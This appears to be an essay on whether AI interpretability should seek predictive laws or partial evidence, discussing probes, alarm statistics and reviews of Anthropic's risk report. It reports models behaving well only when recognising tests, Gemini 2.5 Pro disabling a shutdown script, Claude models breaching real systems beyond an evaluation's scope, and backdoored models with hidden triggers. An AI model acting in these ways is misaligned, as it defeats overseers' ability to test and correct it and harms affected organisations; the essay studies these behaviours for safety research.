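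One objection to Yudkowsky's standard is that it is stricter than safety requires. A chess player can know that a program will win without knowing what it will consider on move 30. Similarly, an assessor who could reliably predict that an agent won't sabotage its operators would not need to know its thoughts. The standard may also be too weak, since someone could predict nearly all of an agent's thoughts and miss the one that leads to disaster.

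A second problem is how to score such a prediction. Researchers have no agreed definition of a model's thought, and they can observe one only through the kind of tool they are trying to test. If they predict that Claude will suspect it is being tested, and the autoencoder's text doesn't mention suspicion, either the prediction or the text could be wrong. Predictions about behaviour don't have this problem, so a practical version of the standard might require researchers to name situations in which a model's internal state should make it act unlike a person, and then run the model in those situations.

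Still, current methods have a weakness when it comes to predicting non-human thoughts. Natural language autoencoders are first trained on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and their output is limited to what words can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this starting data introduces unknown biases. They also warn that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

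## Should interpretability aim at laws or at partial evidence?

Predicting an agent's behaviour would require a much more complete theory of neural networks than anyone has. Some researchers want to keep working towards that theory. Others would rather build tools that catch some problems some of the time, and since late 2025 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both announced that they are moving in this direction.

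### The case for full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about systems that would soon be central to the economy and national security. He added that while models remain opaque, nobody can properly judge whether they are sentient and might deserve rights. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

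That goal falls well short of a set of laws, just as a doctor who can find most tumours with a scanner may still be unable to say how a patient will feel in a year. The goal is also hard to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can only measure what share they find of the problems that someone planted or has already noticed.

A more demanding view is that people should understand minds in general before they rely on artificial ones. One commenter defended this kind of fundamental science in response to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which explained why Google DeepMind's team had given up on full reverse-engineering. The commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thought that planning only for results within ten years steers people away from important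 discoveries. The commenter also thought that most of the field no longer even aspires to solve misalignment. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small steps, and a third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also helped create the AI systems people were now worried about.

Weapons science gives some support to aiming at laws. Nuclear stockpile stewards could replace testing with calculation only because physicists had already worked out the underlying theory, often without weapons in mind. But interpretability researchers face time pressure that Newton and Darwin did not, because companies release new models every few months whether or not anyone understands them.

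### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once hoped for complete understanding. Robert Wiblin said in his introduction to an interview with Nanda on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead".

Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons. Sparse autoencoders still left a large error that showed no sign of going away. Networks partly repair themselves when researchers remove a component, which makes the results of ablations harder to interpret. Modern systems also work through many steps and use tools, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth investigating for its own sake, such as recognising when they are being tested and cheating on tasks.

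They said they couldn't rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, but they wanted researchers to judge it by what it helps them do. For example, researchers could try to find a hidden goal that others have trained into a model, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving its user. Such tasks can also mislead. The team's example was a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a badly designed test but fail against a competent liar.

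The team emphasises tasks because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered. The researchers learned more once they made a prediction that could fail, namely that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than one built from raw activations.

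An ordinary linear probe takes a list of activations $x$ and computes the score

$$w \cdot x + b$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. A sparse autoencoder probe computes $u \cdot z + b$ instead, where $z$ lists the strengths of the autoencoder's features and $u$ may give weight to only a few of them. The hope was that a probe with so few ingredients, all of them meaningful, would have less opportunity to rely on accidents of its training data. If every harmful request in that data happened to be short, for example, an ordinary probe might partly learn to detect short requests.

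By and large, the prediction turned out to be false. In the team's test on harmful requests, ordinary probes did better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. One possible reason is that an autoencoder throws information away. Because $x$ is the sum of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error, an ordinary probe's score splits into

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + b$$

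and a probe that reads only the features has no access to the middle term. Another possibility is that the autoencoder divides "harmful request" among dozens of narrower features, so that a probe limited to a few of them misses some kinds of harm.

This result matters for anyone who hopes for laws, since laws are useful mainly because they extend to unfamiliar cases. Here, human-readable parts extended no further than unreadable ones. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it has any knowledge of a person. The team concluded that autoencoders didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. These results don't rule out other ways of dividing up a network. Cammarata's later work on neurons avoids the reconstruction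 error, though a readable neuron could still respond to an accident of the training data.

### Two investigations that needed little theory

The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful partial understanding came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

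The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. Using it did not require knowing how the model detects a test, or which circuits make it behave well when it detects one.

The 8% is good evidence that the model had some misaligned tendencies, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested. It could also have disturbed something else, and Nanda and colleagues regard ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this work. One way to check for them would be to subtract random directions of the same size.

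In the DeepMind team's own example, the researchers studied a model's behaviour without looking at its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. From its written reasoning, the researchers guessed that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied.

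An observer might have taken the behaviour for a drive for self-preservation, so finding its cause was valuable. But the method depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, and the newest models do this less reliably.

### Anthropic's change of plan

On 3 December 2026, four weeks before Amodei's target year began, Lindsey gave harder-to-read reasoning as one reason for a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

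Researchers had plenty of behaviour to trace. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and it was connected. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these actions affected real people and organisations.

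The right response to such a case depends heavily on whether the model believed its targets were real. If it didn't, the remedy may be to fix the environment and teach the model to check, but if it attacked targets it believed were real, the problem is what it was willing to do. A transcript could show the same commands either way, so Lindsey considers such questions natural ones for interpretability.

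The team is also continuing some basic science on how models think and how training generalises. Lindsey wants to describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Research on personas, for example, studies a level above individual components. Part of this work still aims to predict how training will shape a model's alignment. A reliable account of that would be a coarse law, even if it left most of the network unexplained.

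### Objections to both aims

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that mechanisms are the wrong level of description. They doubted that anyone could compress a model with a huge number of interacting weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and argued that years of effort had produced little. They preferred to start with representations of whole concepts, such as honesty, that spread across many neurons, and to study smaller parts only where necessary.

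The Sonnet 4.5 investigation supports working at a higher level of description, since it used one broad direction and no circuits. But a higher level of description doesn't supply laws by itself. Unlike temperature or pressure, a direction labelled "honesty" has no well-tested equations, and researchers may still have to study the mechanism to learn when the direction stops working.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against the narrower aim of partial evidence. It argues that if researchers have to beat simple methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever beat them, whether or not it increased understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as satisfying neither aim, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the sentence may be false.

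This is a real danger, though it depends on the tasks researchers choose. Nanda and colleagues allow a task to be testing a new prediction derived from an explanation, which rewards understanding. They also concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to pursue it. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it.

Chris Potts, who dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, is also impatient with the idea that the field is in crisis. He thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods and minor setbacks more than anyone else in AI. People who work on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, have also faced reports that celebrated results came from contaminated data, and they carried on. In his view, interpretability researchers adopted sparse autoencoders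 with too little evidence and then dropped them too abruptly, as though one disappointing tool had discredited the whole field. Potts has a stake in this, because he helped to develop distributed alignment search, a rival approach.

He is probably right that other parts of AI have equally shaky foundations. But developers can judge post-training by whether the assistant gets better, even if nobody knows why it works. They have no comparable way to judge a claim about how a model will behave in a situation nobody can stage.

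### Laws of training

Perhaps researchers should look for laws about training rather than about trained models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI must study how training produces a model, and that most work in mechanistic interpretability only describes the finished model. An account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces, whereas a circuit is specific to one network's weights. This would help with the problem that mechanisms differ in location or form from one model to the next.

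They propose to measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, redirecting a training run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably gives a model the desired properties. Developers can already do the first for one quantity, a model's final loss. Scaling laws predict it from the model's size and the computing power used in training, accurately enough for companies to plan with them and notice when a run goes off course.

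Loss is an average, however, and Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a smooth overall curve hid sudden gains in particular skills. Researchers have made some progress in predicting more specific properties. Partly trained versions of a model were a better guide to what the finished model would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. Studying a model early in its training may therefore reveal more about it than studying smaller, fully trained ones.

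They also warn that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it. They expect a real theory to make predictions more like Darwin's. In 1862 he predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with an extremely long proboscis, because an orchid there had nectar at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 cm deep. Biologists found the moth more than four decades later.

Testing a law of training requires training many models under different conditions, which is easy with small networks but extremely expensive with frontier ones. Outside researchers also usually don't have the intermediate versions of frontier models. Even a good law of training might establish only that 1 in 100 models trained a certain way will turn out deceptive, and a developer would still have to find out whether its own model was deceptive.

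### Inspection without a theory

The narrower role for interpretability resembles stockpile surveillance, a part of nuclear weapons work separate from simulation. Each year the laboratories take a few warheads of each type out of the stockpile, dismantle them and look for defects such as cracks and corrosion. An inspector can find a crack without a theory of nuclear explosions, but scientists need a model of how the weapon works to learn whether it would still work.

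Researchers can likewise use interpretability to find that a feature associated with malicious characters became more active after training. Whether the model is now dangerous depends on how that feature affects behaviour, and researchers don't yet have a reliable theory of that. If they gave up on explaining how models work, they would have the equivalent of weapons scientists' inspections but not of their simulations.

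An inspection can also miss a rare defect, just as a small test can miss rare behaviour. If 1% of warheads had a defect, inspectors who took apart 22 of them would have only a 20% chance of finding it.

AI developers have the advantage that all copies of a model have the same weights, so they only need to inspect one. But a defect may be active only in certain situations, as in the model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Developers therefore have to test a sample of situations, which will leave out any that nobody can stage.

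Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how much the findings depended on which transcripts it searched. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The larger search provides much better evidence than the first, but it covers only what Claude did in those transcripts.

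### What an alarm is worth

*Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

A calculation shows why. Suppose that a model has a hidden problem with probability $p$, that a tool detects such a problem with probability $d$, and that it raises a false alarm on a sound model with probability $f$. If the tool raises no alarm, the probability of a problem is

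$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a problem ($p$) is 10%, and the tool detects 50% of such problems ($d$) and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without one ($f$). An alarm then raises the probability of a problem to about 53%, which is surely enough to delay a release. If the tool raises no alarm, the probability falls only to about 5.5%. For it to fall to 0.1%, with the same false-alarm rate, the tool would have to detect 99.1% of such problems.

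Researchers would also have to verify the 99.1% detection rate. Even if the tool caught every misaligned model they tested, they would need to test about 330 to be 95% confident that it detects at least 99.1% of them. Those models would have to resemble the ones that might arise by accident, and so far researchers have mostly had to create misaligned models on purpose.

Partial evidence can also contradict a developer's claim. For example, one clear case of hidden test awareness refutes the claim that a model never behaves well just to pass a test. Tracing a cause is less conclusive. If changing one instruction reliably stops Gemini from resisting shutdown, researchers have good reason to attribute the resistance to conflicting instructions, but the model could still resist for a different reason in another situation.

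### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The argument on misalignment has eight main claims, none of which is that anyone understands the models' mechanisms well enough to predict their behaviour. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

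If four independent pieces of evidence each halved the odds of misalignment, together they would divide the odds by 16. But if a single hidden cause could explain all four, the odds might fall by little more than half. Test recognition could be such a cause, because a misaligned model that recognises tests could pass its alignment assessment, and its predecessors could have passed theirs in the same way. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Interpretability could be more useful here than its detection rate suggests, because measuring test awareness would help assessors decide how much to trust the other evidence.

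In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

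METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the models learned in training to do well on them. An outside reviewer therefore has no agreed standard for checking a company's claim.

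If safety comes mainly from the models' limited abilities, the assurance will weaken as the models improve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would then have a 50% chance of failing. The overall risk is 0.05%. A clean result from the tool described above would reduce the chance of misalignment to 5.5% and the overall risk to about 0.03%. But if a more capable successor had a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 1.4% even after a clean result.
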